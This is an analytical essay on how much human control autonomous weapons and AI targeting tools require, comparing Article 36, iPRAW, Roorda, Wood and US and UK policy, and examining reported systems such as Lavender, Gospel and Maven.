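The information behind an approval starts to go out of date as soon as staff record it. Article 36 argues that, in equally complex surroundings, control declines as a weapon operates over a larger area or for longer. People and vehicles come and go in ways the commander could not foresee, and the commander's own intentions may change. Israel's Harpy NG, a newer version of the radar-hunting Harpy, can search for up to nine hours, which is long enough for an enemy to move a radar next to a school.

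A fighter can also surrender or suffer a disabling wound, and in either case the law forbids attacking him. If either happens after the attack is planned, even careful planners could not have known about it.

But conditions change faster in some places than in others. Article 36 accepts that a commander may understand a large area of sea better than a small area on land. Planners can also set tight limits. If they restrict a weapon to one empty valley for five minutes, the operator's picture of the valley will probably stay accurate. A person at the final step also needs a current view of the scene to respond to a change. Requiring confirmation from a launch truck 50 kilometres away would not help the surrendering fighter unless the weapon sent back a picture clear enough to show his raised hands.

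There may also be no specific target for anyone to judge until an AWS finds something. According to Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019), nobody evaluates the sensor data before the weapon applies force. If the weapon targets people, its target profile may rely on outlines, features or gestures. A planner can describe a man carrying a long object but cannot decide in advance whether a particular man is holding a rifle or a rake. Someone still has to make that distinction, even though lawyers disagree about whether the law requires a judgment on each individual target.

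This reasoning applies to people and moving objects, but much less to the F-16's target, a compound that analysts had studied long before the mission and knew far better than the pilot did. It is also stricter than Article 36's original formula, which allows one attack to cover several objects. Under that formula, a commander who has seen a column of tanks may fire several guided munitions at it without deciding which tank each will hit.

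### A human decision to kill

Some opponents of AWS would object even to a weapon that made fewer mistakes than soldiers do. In their view, a machine that compares sensor readings with a target profile cannot recognise the victim as a human being or choose to hold back, as a person can. Amoroso and Tamburrini base this objection on human dignity, and argue that decisions affecting people's lives, physical integrity and property should be made entirely by human beings. Human Rights Watch calls for a pre-emptive ban, arguing that fully autonomous weapons would violate the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. It relies on the Martens Clause, a provision of the law of war that invokes both.

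Article 36 also argues that if machines made proportionality judgments, the law would no longer rest on the moral decisions of individual people. Proportionality has no formula, so each decision requires a moral judgment. In its view, the law has force because people who could break it repeatedly choose to comply, and because they argue over its meaning.

However, soldiers already kill many people they have never considered as individuals. An artillery crew may never see its victims, and the F-16 pilot does not know who is inside the compound. If killing people without considering each of them is wrong, many accepted attacks are wrong for the same reason. A defender of the dignity argument could reply that the gunners at least chose to strike that place at that time, whereas nobody makes that choice with an AWS. The difference is real, but it lies in how precisely a person chose the strike,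 and sufficiently narrow limits on where and when the AWS can attack would reduce it.

Article 36's own papers also complicate the claim that a machine decides who dies. The organisation insisted in 2016 that machines are not legal agents and merely carry out a process that a commander anticipates. If so, the commander who launches the weapon makes the decision, and the objection is that the commander does not know whom it will kill. This is a better objection because it does not depend on treating the machine as having a mind.

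Either version of the argument is strongest against weapons that target people or occupied vehicles, and has little bearing on a gun that destroys incoming missiles. The United States does not accept even a general bar on delegating targeting tasks. Its *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) states that the US directive reflects a deliberate choice to permit weapons programmed to make targeting "decisions", and that forces have already used autonomy sensibly to identify, select and engage targets.

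### Someone to hold responsible

Suppose an AWS destroys a bus full of civilians. The programmer did not know where anyone would use the weapon, the legal reviewer relied on the tests, and the commander had no reason to expect the bus. Amoroso and Tamburrini warn that everyone involved may defend themselves by citing their limited role or the weapon's unpredictability. Criminal responsibility requires intent, knowledge or recklessness, and prosecutors might not be able to prove any of these against anyone, even though a soldier who knowingly fired on the same bus would face trial. If a person had to confirm the target, investigators could at least ask what that person saw and why they went ahead.

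The need for an identifiable decision does not show that the decision has to come at the end. Article 36 treats a person's choice to activate the weapon as the main reference point for accountability, and with a loitering munition this may be hours before the strike. *Meaningful human command* (2023) looks to an earlier stage and proposes "advance control directives" as a way to establish moral and legal responsibility for the use of AWS. If such directives work, investigators could examine a decision and the person responsible for it even if nobody had approved each target. However, a commander who gave careful instructions could still claim that nobody could have foreseen the attack on the bus.

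A confirmation at the last step can also direct blame at the wrong person. If analysts mistake a clinic for a barracks and the F-16 bombs it, the pilot is the easiest person to identify but may be among the least to blame. Article 36 expects an investigation to begin with the person who acted, but wants accountability to extend to the people who supplied the technology and the information.

### A rule for every force

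Not every armed force has NATO's boards and target lists. A militia leader may choose a target over the telephone, so rules about target folders and validation would mean little to such a group. But even in a militia, someone or something must release force, and the same rule about that step can apply to both a militia and an alliance. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic is particularly concerned about autonomous weapons spreading to dictatorships and armed groups with little regard for international law.

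Such groups might ignore the rule. Article 36 expects a treaty to stigmatise the weapons, making even states that do not join it less likely to develop or use them. If fewer states order them, militias will find fewer to buy or steal. But this would not affect groups that build their own from commercial drones.

Rules about earlier decisions need not depend on NATO's procedures either. The duties in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I apply whether people plan an attack at a headquarters or over the telephone. The advantage of a rule about the last step is that outsiders don't need to understand how a particular force organises its planning.

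### The iPRAW panel on control during execution

The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW) developed one of the more detailed accounts of control near the end of the cycle. Digital Watch's *The human role in LAWS* (2018) reports that the German foreign ministry funded this independent group, which included robotics engineers, lawyers, political scientists and former military personnel. iPRAW's *Focus on the Human-Machine Relations in LAWS* (2018) concludes that machines should depend on people when executing the targeting cycle. Operators need enough control for the result to reflect their intention, because otherwise nobody can properly hold them legally accountable or ethically responsible for it.

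iPRAW divided control into understanding the situation and being able to intervene. Engineers have to build both into the weapon, which the panel calls control by design, and commanders have to provide for both in their procedures, which it calls control in use. For example, a video link that shows the operator what the weapon has detected is control by design, while an order that the operator examine the video before allowing a strike is control in use.

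At the upper end of iPRAW's scale of human control, the operator regularly updates their understanding of the situation and must act to start the attack. At the lower end is "boxed autonomy", in which people gather information and set limits beforehand, but nobody can immediately see the situation or intervene. In a later statement to the GGE, iPRAW warned that limits on time and space can reduce the harm an AWS does inside the box but do not make the system more predictable. It also wanted weapons to stop using force immediately when they fail, and to give operators enough time and information to understand what has happened.

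iPRAW did not require one person to hold all this control. The statement allows for authority spread among several people, and iPRAW's *Focus on Human Control* (2019) links human decisions to the legal concept of an attack, much as Article 36 had done. ICRAC welcomed the distinction between design and use in March 2019, but insisted that operators, commanders and planners judge every attack "at the time of that attack".

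The panel's statement compares two weapons that both select and engage targets by themselves. One shoots down incoming munitions, and the other also strikes the place they came from. iPRAW thought that good design and continued supervision could provide meaningful control over the interceptor. But someone has to understand the situation at the source of the fire and make a legal judgment before the second weapon strikes back, since the enemy may have fired from the courtyard of a block of flats.

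### Different privileges for different weapons

If every weapon needed a person to approve each target, Phalanx would lose much of its value, because a crew facing several fast missiles at once could not examine them one by one. Amoroso and Tamburrini agree that a single rule strict enough for a city would be too strict for missile defence. They also reject a single permissive rule. Under the Dutch "wider loop" approach, as they describe it, commanders exercise control when they plan the attack, and the weapon may then act without human restraint. They consider this unhelpful for targets nobody knew about during planning, and dangerous where civilians are present.

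They propose different minimum levels of control for different uses. They take these levels, with small changes, from Sharkey's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), which adapted them from research on how people work with machines.

| Level | Who does what | Where Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects and engages the target and starts the attack | Everywhere |
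| L2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them | Everywhere |
| L3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack | Planned strikes on known targets; unplanned targets in simple, predictable surroundings, once a person confirms that no civilians or civilian objects are there |
| L4 | The weapon selects and engages, while a supervisor can override it | Defence of occupied sites or vehicles, as with Phalanx, Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS |
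| L5 | The weapon selects and attacks under goals set during planning or activation | Nowhere |

L1 and L2 are the default. States would have to agree on any exception internationally and write it as an "if-then" rule based on the weapon's task, its surroundings and how it works. For example, if a weapon only defends an occupied ship against missiles, a supervisor with a veto may be enough. A weapon that can loiter, learn or operate in a swarm is harder to predict, which favours a higher level of control.

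A munition that hunts radars without further human input operates at L5, so this scheme would prohibit that use. An army could keep using the munition only if a person chose or approved the target, which would require a working link and a clear enough picture. Some weapons can be modified to allow this. Britain's Brimstone missile originally searched for targets by itself, but the rules of engagement in Afghanistan did not permit this. In 2007, the Royal Air Force asked for a modified version that let a person select the target with a laser.

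The scheme answers the objection about missile defence, though not entirely through human control. Phalanx qualifies because a supervisor can override it, but the supervisor may not have time to, and using it at sea is acceptable mainly because of what it shoots at and where. The scheme also needs a tighter definition of defence. A commander could describe an automatic counterattack as defending an occupied base and claim that L4 is enough, although iPRAW wanted a fresh human judgment in that case. An agreed rule would have to limit L4 to intercepting incoming weapons.

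Amoroso and Tamburrini accept L3 for planned strikes because people have already made the targeting decisions during planning. The operator still has to approve the strike, but the scheme requires less at this last step. That is hard to reconcile with treating the final interaction as a complete measure of control, because the same approval may be enough for a compound that analysts have studied for months but far too little for a vehicle that software found a minute ago.

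## The case for judging control across the whole process

Some lawyers, philosophers and officers judge human control by everything people decide about a strike, from the first list of target categories to the launch. Suppose a commander limits a weapon to striking warships in one stretch of sea for the next hour. If the weapon keeps to those limits, proponents of this view would say that people controlled the attack even though nobody watched its last seconds. They argue that a rule about the final engagement step alone can prohibit a weapon that people have carefully confined while allowing a strike in which someone pressed a button knowing almost nothing about the target.

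### Where people select targets

In the diplomatic talks on autonomous weapons, "selecting" a target usually means something a weapon does just before it fires. Ekelhof argues that under NATO's procedure, staff select targets mainly during target development, often months before anyone releases a weapon. She concludes that selection is a critical function of targeting that need not involve a weapon, and that people in the debate who concentrate on weapons are looking at only a small part of the targeting process.

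Her article's claim that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 per cent of targeting is weaker support than it looks. It comes from one Pentagon intelligence specialist she interviewed in May 2017, and she does not vouch for it. The figure could refer to hours worked, people employed or decisions made. Even if it is right, doing most of the work does not mean having most of the control, because a pilot who takes ten seconds to notice a bus and hold fire can overturn months of analysis.

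Ekelhof's account of software is more persuasive. When she was writing, a video feed from a single drone needed at least three technicians, and US analysts spent about 80 per cent of their time on chores such as counting objects and typing the results into a spreadsheet. They could process only 10 to 15 per cent of the data. The Pentagon set up Project Maven to automate some of this work. But software that selects which clips an analyst sees, or labels a man as a combatant, can affect who is put on a target list even if a person approves every strike. She thinks such software may influence targeting at least as much as autonomy in a weapon.

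She doesn't treat this as a loss of control in itself. Software may reveal connections that analysts would miss and give commanders a better picture of the area. But she argues that each decision, whether a person or a program contributes to it, limits what people further down the chain can decide.

This is good evidence that a person at the last step is not enough, but it does not show that a person there is unnecessary. Ekelhof wrote mostly about deliberate targets, and a target folder on a military compound doesn't help with a truck that no analyst has seen.

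### The point of no return

Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, argues that people can control a strike without being present at the end. He writes that every use of force has a moment after which nobody can influence its direct violent effects, and he calls the choice to go past that moment the central decision. A sniper makes that decision by pulling the trigger. If a crew can reprogram a cruise missile in flight, the moment comes when reprogramming stops being feasible. If a platform searches an area for enemy tanks and fires by itself, the moment comes when someone launches it, before it has found any tanks.

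Whoever makes the central decision must ask whether the expected effects will be lawful and consistent with orders. Roorda thinks the answer depends on how much that person knows about at least five things:

- the situation at the time of the decision
- how the weapon will function and what effects it will have
- how the situation might change before those effects occur
- how accurate the intelligence is
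- what the law and the orders require

If the person deciding on an attack is not convinced by what they know that its effects will be lawful, they must postpone the decision and continue planning, or cancel the attack. Roorda lists many ways for planners to reduce their uncertainty. They can choose types of target that don't resemble anything civilian in the area, make the area smaller or shorten the time between the decision and the strike. They can also cordon off the area, warn people, collect more intelligence or use a different weapon.

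The argument depends on Roorda's reading of the law, in which no rule requires a weapon to tell a soldier from a civilian or weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Critics of autonomous weapons often object that no machine can do either. Roorda replies that the law requires a lawful result, whether that result comes from the weapon's own abilities or from the way people use it. Even a crude weapon may therefore be lawful in an empty desert, and sophistication does not guarantee that a weapon will be lawful in a town. He expects commanders to restrict sophisticated weapons more tightly, because it will be harder to predict what the software will do.

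NATO's procedure supports Roorda less fully than he suggests. Even in dynamic targeting, when a force comes across a vehicle of an approved type, staff must gather more data about it and someone with the right authority must approve the attack. With the tank-hunting platform, the operator replaces both steps with limits chosen before launch. Those limits may be good enough, but NATO doctrine offers little precedent for omitting the later checks. Roorda seems aware of this difficulty, because one of his suggested safeguards is to limit operations that lead to dynamic targeting.

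### The Dutch "wider loop" and command in advance

Roorda says that anyone who claims autonomous weapons take people "out of the loop" must have a very narrow loop in mind. The Dutch government's "wider loop", which Amoroso and Tamburrini reject, includes planning the attack and deciding to launch it. Ekelhof, whose research the Dutch defence and foreign ministries commissioned, quotes the government's March 2016 position that "meaningful human control is required in the deployment of autonomous weapon systems". Because this wording ties control to deployment, using a munition that finds its own target an hour after launch could satisfy it.

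*Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes "advance control directives", which rest on a similar idea. They are named after the directives in which patients record what treatment they would accept if they became unable to say. A commander would record in advance what an autonomous system may do when events move too fast for deliberation. One weakness of the proposal is that a weapon out of contact with its operator applies its settings even if they do not fit the situation, whereas a doctor or relative can work out what a patient would have wanted.

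### Limits as a form of control

In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, the philosopher Wood (2026) defends limits set in advance as a form of control. If he sets his office thermostat to 72 degrees Fahrenheit, he controls the temperature even though the heating turns itself on and off. If a colleague with a medical condition visits and finds the room too cold, the thermostat cannot take account of that. The fault lies with the person who forgot to change the setting, and that person had control throughout.

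Wood answers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, two philosophers who argue that a system under meaningful human control must respond to the moral reasons of the people behind it. They say autonomous weapons fail this test because such weapons cannot follow the reasoning that international law requires. Wood objects that the law does not require weapons to reason and that most tools people control could not pass the test.

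Wood borrows two terms from Sean Welsh. In the "policy loop", people define the rules a weapon will follow, and in the "firing loop", the weapon carries them out. Wood believes that people need to be in the policy loop but not the firing loop. He points out that requiring direct control over every attack would prohibit many existing missile defences, and he calls some versions of meaningful human control a ban in disguise.

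His main example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration. It can distinguish tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. Its users might keep it away from farms and building sites, or launch it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be driving heavy machinery. They could load a list of markings it must never attack, or add a camera and require every sensor to agree before it fires. On soft ground, where a tank causes little vibration, they might switch the vibration sensor off.

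Each planning choice rules out some mistakes if the facts behind it are right. Farmers sometimes harvest at night, so a planner who restricts the hours of an attack without checking when people work in that district does not know which mistakes the restriction prevents.

Wood also distinguishes systems that extend a person's will from systems to which people hand over their will. Someone who launches the anti-tank weapon has already decided what it should destroy, while someone using a decision-support system may simply defer to its recommendations. Wood thinks the second person can end up with less control, even though they approve every strike. Amoroso and Tamburrini's levels of control rank the two cases in the opposite order. Which ranking is better depends a good deal on how often people defer to the software.

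Wood's defence assumes that states and soldiers are trying to obey the law, calls for narrow limits on area and time, and excludes weapons that keep learning during a mission.

### One hour at sea

The sea offers the most favourable case for this view, and navies have already built weapons of roughly this kind. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026) describes an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile that the US Navy developed in the 1980s. A crew would fire it towards an enemy ship beyond the horizon, and on arrival the missile would use its own radar to search the wide area where the ship might have gone. The Navy never used it against an enemy. Another American weapon, the CAPTOR mine, lay on the seabed, listened for submarines and launched a torpedo at any it detected. Its designers made it ignore surface ships.

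Imagine a newer weapon that searches a square of sea 20 nautical miles across for one hour. It attacks only ships whose shape and radar emissions match a type of enemy frigate. The commander must decide whether to launch it and can't call it back after launch.

Answering Roorda's five questions takes the commander a lot of work. A patrol aircraft reports only two enemy frigates in the square, but a cargo ship travelling at 20 knots covers 20 nautical miles in an hour, so a ship outside the square could be well inside it before the weapon stops searching. To rule this out, the aircraft would have to check a square 60 nautical miles across, with nine times the area, and a faster ship could still get in. The navy can warn ships to stay away, but a civilian ship that ignores the warning does not become a lawful target.

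The commander also needs test results showing how often the weapon mistakes other vessels for a frigate. Several navies may operate the same class of ship with the same radar. The weapon then cannot distinguish an enemy ship from a neutral one by its signature, so someone has to establish where the neutral warships are.

The weapon would not detect some changes, such as a frigate surrendering or taking on hundreds of passengers from a sinking ferry. The commander can only estimate how likely such an event is within the hour. If there are no ferry routes nearby and no sign that the frigates are about to surrender, the risk may be very small.

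A commander who has done all this could satisfy Roorda's test, and Wood would regard the strike as an extension of the commander's will. Amoroso and Tamburrini would still prohibit it unless a person chose or approved the frigate as the target. That requirement seems hard to justify by civilian safety, because a person looking at a screen would add little in a stretch of sea containing only two frigates. Article 36's original formula would probably allow the launch, since an informed commander deliberately starts a single, limited attack.

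The result depends heavily on the length of time and the amount of traffic. In a week, the cargo ship could travel 3,360 nautical miles, roughly the width of the Atlantic, and the aircraft's survey would be almost worthless. In a strait with a ferry every 20 minutes, even the original hour would be too long. The idea that people can exercise control through limits is not enough to determine at what point between an hour and a week they lose that control.

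### "Appropriate" judgment in US policy

Directive 3000.09 makes a version of this view official US policy. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which people can exercise before the weapon is activated, so the standard doesn't require a person to approve each target. Deveraux was still working from the January 2023 edition in January 2026.

The directive makes the phrase somewhat more specific by setting requirements. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time frame and an area consistent with what the commander and operator intend. Testers must show that it works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The armed services must also make sure operators understand what the weapon can and cannot do.

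At the UN talks in 2018, the US delegation gave the example of an autonomous weapon confined to an enemy headquarters complex. Since the whole complex would be a military objective, the delegation compared using the weapon there to firing artillery at the complex.

Deveraux, a US Army major writing in a personal capacity, complains that the short directive uses the word "appropriate" nearly two dozen times. The directive covers in detail who may approve a weapon's development but says little about when a commander may use one. Its instruction to use such weapons with "appropriate care" and within the law is general enough to apply to a rifle. He proposes four sets of rules to fill the gap.

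| Heading | What Deveraux proposes |
|---|---|
| Certification | The people who plan attacks with these weapons or operate them complete special training and earn a formal qualification. |
| Authority | Orders state which commanders may release which weapons. A division or joint task force might control those that operate deep in enemy territory, while brigades or battalions could release less controversial ones. |
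| Restrictions | Staff work through a checklist that covers flight paths, engagement areas, permitted targets, the time the weapon may spend without human contact and the reasons for using it. |
| Accountability | Units report and investigate unintended engagements, and a shared database collects the lessons, as already happens with aviation accidents. |

He takes his central test from Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense. Under this test, a launch meets the standard of appropriate judgment if trained and certified staff have planned a lawful attack. The test is clearer than the directive, and a soldier could follow it. But it is based on whether the staff completed a process, which gives outsiders only indirect evidence of how much the staff knew about the target area.

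### The British position

Britain spreads human control over an even longer period. The United Kingdom's *Input to UN Secretary-General's Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, submitted in 2024, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" at many points in a weapon's life, including when people write its specification, test it, approve it for service, train its users, plan operations and deploy it. Together, this involvement must provide enough meaningful human control to satisfy the law and British policy. The right type and timing depend on the weapon's purpose, its surroundings, the threat and the time available.

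The United Kingdom denies that its approach shifts responsibility for a bad strike from commanders to developers. Developers must work to a specification that lets users rely on the weapon, but once it is in use, the trained operators and the commanders at every level are accountable for it.

The government also says that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. But the submission defines such weapons narrowly, as ones that operate without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility. A radar-hunting munition with carefully chosen limits would probably fall outside that definition, even though it selects and engages targets by itself.

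### Too early and too permissive

Campaigners had already criticised Britain's approach, fearing that it gave too much weight to early research and development. The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Letter to the UK government*, which Article 36 published in November 2020, accepted that human involvement matters throughout a weapon's life but called for more attention to how people would control specific decisions on the battlefield. The signatories included Article 36's managing director, Richard Moyes, and representatives of Amnesty International UK and Drone Wars UK.

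This criticism weakens Roorda's and Wood's arguments less. The letter asked for duties to control where and for how long a system operates, and to specify its targets, and Roorda and Wood rely on the same kinds of limit. Roorda and the campaigners disagree mostly about whether states need new binding rules to impose those limits. The campaigners want a treaty, whereas he thinks the demand for meaningful human control adds nothing to existing law. The government also sees no gap in the law. According to Article 36, the government agreed in its reply of January 2021 that human control should be the focus of international talks, but did not explain what humanitarian benefits it expected from automation.

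Amoroso and Tamburrini's more fundamental objection is that the Dutch wider loop is too permissive about attacks near civilians and about targets that nobody knew of during planning.

Roorda argues that civilians are protected because a planner may not launch the weapon unless convinced that the attack will be lawful. That rule would exclude most uses in a city. But it relies on the planner's own estimate, and a commander who badly needs a valley to be empty of civilians may be too easily convinced that it is. A second person who looks at the target later, with newer information, might correct the mistake.

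Supporters of judging control across the whole process can argue that planners approve a class of target and need not know about every target in it. This is reasonable for enemy frigates, which remain lawful targets almost all the time. The argument works badly for people, who may be wounded or trying to surrender.

### Whether a planner can fail the test

If every weapon has a designer and someone to switch it on, one could say that people control every weapon, but then the word "control" would exclude nothing. Deveraux comes close to accepting this. He wants the Pentagon to redefine the loop to include all decisions about a weapon's design and use, so that no weapon could count as outside human control. Under his proposal, staff who lacked certification or authority, or who ignored a restriction, would have broken the rules for using the weapon but would not have lost control of it.

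Wood sets a low minimum for control. Users must be competent, meaning they know a weapon well enough to foresee what it will do and to set suitable limits. A commander who launches a system without understanding it would not meet this standard. But Wood says a person who fires blindly into the air still has meaningful control of the gun and is exercising that control negligently and criminally. In his account, most reckless attacks therefore violate other rules and are not failures of control.

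Roorda demands more, requiring the planner to be convinced that the effects will be lawful. He cites NATO doctrine that recklessness, negligence and "willful blindness" are no excuse, so a sincere but careless belief would not be enough. But he takes his minimum standard from the existing law of war, and therefore considers the separate idea of meaningful human control redundant.

Supporters of the whole-process view are criticised for offering no fixed threshold, but they reasonably reply that any single figure would prohibit harmless attacks or permit dangerous ones. An hour, for example, may be safe at sea but far too long in a market town. The law already sets out what commanders must achieve, and they need freedom in how to achieve it.

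One of Deveraux's own scenarios shows how much this leaves to the planner. He imagines loitering munitions watching a main supply route that the enemy must use, with permission to attack any group of three or more vehicles. He accepts that they might strike without anyone knowing at the time. Three aid lorries would fit that profile, so a certified staff with the proper authority could complete the checklist and still approve a profile that allows an attack on a relief convoy. Deveraux and Roorda could both say that a competent planner would have foreseen this and changed the profile, and that investigators could hold the planner to account. But unless someone reviews the profile before launch, the error may go unnoticed until the munitions have destroyed the convoy.

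## The case for regulating the earlier stages in their own right

If software had put the aid convoy on a target list and an officer had approved the strike, no rule about autonomous weapons would have applied, because a person would have made the final choice. Some campaigners and researchers therefore want separate rules for the software and staff work that produce targets, whichever weapon the force later uses.

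Even strict rules about the last step can fail to cover software that suggests targets. Amoroso and Tamburrini would let software suggest targets anywhere as long as a person chooses among them. Article 36's 2013 formula is stricter and requires the people behind an attack to know why they are treating something as a target. An officer who sees only a name and a score does not know that. But because the formula applies to a particular attack, it does not settle what data the software may learn from, how high a score must be, or how many targets a day a commander may demand.

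### How software produces a ranked list

Two Israeli officers have publicly described how such software can rank people. In 2021 Yossi Sariel, the head of the signals intelligence division Unit 8200, published a book that proposed a "target machine". In February 2023 the unit's head of AI and data science gave a presentation on a tool for finding unknown militants. Human Rights Watch (2024) believes the tool was either Lavender, the best known of Israel's targeting systems, or another built on the same technology.

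Staff begin by collecting records about a population. Sariel's list includes photographs, phone contacts, mobile network data, social media connections and battlefield information. Someone then has to match each record to a person, which is easy to get wrong if, for example, a man has given his old phone to his brother.

Staff then give the software data on people they already believe to be militants, and it looks for characteristics that those people share. Sariel's examples include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. He expected people to choose the first characteristics and the software to find more by itself.

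Everyone else is "unlabelled", meaning that the data does not record whether they are militants. The software scores them by how closely they resemble the examples, a method known as positive-unlabelled learning. An unlabelled man with a high score may be an undiscovered militant or a civilian with similar habits, and the training data cannot show which. Human Rights Watch considers the method inadequate for identifying lawful targets, partly because the law presumes that people are civilians.

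The scores become a target list only when an officer sets a threshold. Lowering the threshold adds people who resemble the examples less closely. Suppose one threshold gives 20,000 names, 90 per cent of them correct, and commanders ask for more. If a lower threshold adds 10,000 names, 70 per cent of them correct, the number of people wrongly listed rises from 2,000 to 5,000. This can happen without any change to the software, even if a person approves every strike.

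### Lavender

Most of the published figures on Lavender come from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the news site Local Call. In it, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers described how the army used the system early in the Gaza war, which began in October 2023.

In earlier wars, "human targets" were senior militants whom the army was willing to bomb at home. Officers built a case against each one by cross-checking evidence of his rank, finding his address and establishing when he was there. They could manage this for a few dozen people. The officers said that after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a human target, whatever his rank. It had not routinely tracked junior members, so it turned to Lavender, which gave almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a score from 1 to 100. At its peak, the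 system marked 37,000 people.

About two weeks into the war, the officers said, staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred marked people and found that Lavender had been right in 90 per cent of cases. The army then let officers act on the list without examining the underlying intelligence or asking why the software had chosen a name. For junior targets, the only remaining identity check was to confirm that the target was a man, for example by listening to his voice. A senior officer, whom the article calls B., spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 names in 206 hours, compared with more than 6,000 hours at ten minutes each.

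A sample of that size can give a fair estimate. If staff checked 300 people, a result of 90 per cent would normally be within about four percentage points of the true figure. It is less clear what they measured, because the article describes the result in one place as accuracy about affiliation with Hamas and in another as accuracy about membership of its military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza, so the first description could include thousands of people who worked for the government and never fought.

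The result also held only for the threshold in use at the time. B. said that when the army ran short of targets, it attacked at a lower threshold, because superiors kept shouting for more. At times a broader definition of a Hamas operative included police and civil defence workers. A source who had worked with Lavender's training team said that the training examples included employees of the Internal Security Ministry, which made the software more likely to pick out civilians with similar phone habits. Ten per cent of 37,000 is 3,700 people, but the number of people wrongly identified could have been considerably higher.

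Some of the deadliest decisions had little to do with software. Two officers said the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant and, on several occasions, more than 100 for a senior commander. For junior targets it preferred unguided bombs, which can destroy a whole building, because precision weapons were expensive and in short supply.

The Israeli military denied that it had such a kill list or used artificial intelligence to incriminate anyone, and said that its systems only assist analysts, who must independently verify that each target is lawful. Fortune (2024) pointed out that the sources were unnamed and that it could not verify their claims. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where Israel used its digital tools, or how far officers combined them with other intelligence. The presentation and Sariel's book support the description of how Lavender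 works, but the claim about 20-second checks relies on the unnamed officers' testimony.

### Gospel and the other tools used in Gaza

Habsora, known in English as Gospel, recommends buildings and other structures as targets. *Stop Saying “AI”* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) lists its inputs as drone footage, intercepted communications, surveillance data and patterns of movement. According to Human Rights Watch, its reported targets include tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants and "power targets", civilian structures that the army attacks to shock people into putting pressure on Hamas.

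More accurate software would not solve the problem with power targets, because the mistake would lie in the category that people chose. Even if Gospel identified a residential tower correctly, the strike would be unlawful unless the tower was a military objective.

Less is known about Gospel's performance than about Lavender's. A headline in The Conversation put its output at 100 targets a day, and the article repeated an earlier +972 report that it generates them "almost automatically". Israel says a person must approve every strike and, as Wood and colleagues note, has likened the system to a glorified Excel sheet. The military made stronger claims on its own website, where it described a very similar tool in 2020 and mentioned Gospel by name in 2023.

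A third tool, Where's Daddy?, tracks the phones of people already marked as targets and alerts operators when they reach a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that Israel uses a tool with this function. The organization considers phone location too inaccurate for this purpose, because someone else may have the phone and the position is often only approximate. +972 Magazine reported several strikes on homes while the intended target was elsewhere.

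Israel also used software to estimate how many civilians were near a target. Its evacuation monitor divided a map of Gaza into 620 blocks and coloured each one according to how many residents had left, based on signals from more than a million phones. Officers told journalists that the map influenced which weapons they used. But Israel had cut off the electricity, so a family whose phone battery had run out could be counted as gone while still at home. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found what appeared to be data from such a system in the code of a public Israeli website, with population figures that matched a ten-year-old census. An officer relying on that map could check the target carefully and still not know who else the bomb would kill.

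### Maven and the war with Iran

The Pentagon started Project Maven for image analysis, but the Maven Smart System, made by the US software company Palantir, now does far more. According to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), US forces reportedly relied on it, together with Anthropic's language model Claude, to identify priority targets and help choose munitions in Operation Epic Fury, the air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Senior officials gave AI-enabled targeting much of the credit for the campaign's speed and scale, and Pentagon figures showed a surge in Maven's use.

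Israel plays down its software, while US commanders have publicly praised theirs for finding potential targets and speeding up decisions. Human Rights Watch gives no figures for how many targets Maven proposed, how many were wrong or how long people spent reviewing them, so readers cannot use its evidence to compare Maven with Lavender. It reports that critics blamed targeting errors and civilian casualties on over-reliance on AI. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic, 2026) cites a news report that a preliminary investigation found the United States at fault for a strike on a school in Iran. It cites another that Democrats asked the Pentagon what part AI had played, though their question does not show that software chose the school.

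Other armed forces are moving in the same direction. At an industry day held by NATO's Task Force Maven in November 2025, participants saw Maven working with a planning tool that recommends courses of action. British troops tried a prototype called Asgard in Estonia in 2025, about four months after the government signed the contract. Its promoters said it could cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes, and a person reportedly remains in the loop.

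### Direct and indirect risk

Blanchard and Bruun call the risk from an autonomous weapon system direct and the risk from a decision-support system indirect, because a person has to act on the support system's mistakes before they harm anyone. Switching the support system off does not help if an officer already believes a false entry. With decision support, safety therefore depends less on limits set in advance than on whether users can challenge, correct or ignore the system's output.

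An indirect risk can be as large as a direct one, or larger. A radar-hunting munition that makes a false match destroys one wrong object, while a mistake in Lavender's training examples could affect the scores it assigns to thousands of people.

The protection the human step gives depends on the surroundings, the system's connection to weapons, and who must authorise its use and how. In some experimental programmes, the software is linked to fire control and can cue a weapon, leaving the operator little to do except approve. Blanchard and Bruun warn that if operators approve recommendations passively, a decision-support system becomes an autonomous weapon system in practice. They think this could happen with Gospel without well-designed procedures, because Israel reportedly built the process to move quickly from recommendation to attack.

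They also find it unclear how far the duty to review new weapons covers software that only gives advice. The ICRC thinks the duty applies if the software is part of a weapon platform or influences how forces use weapons. On a narrower reading, a state would have to review a new rifle but not software that suggests whom to target.

### The call for a moratorium

In a briefing for the June 2026 UN discussions on military AI in Geneva, Human Rights Watch joined Stop Killer Robots in asking states to stop using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions" and to disclose AI's role in their use of force. The briefing does not cover AWS, for which Human Rights Watch wants a separate treaty.

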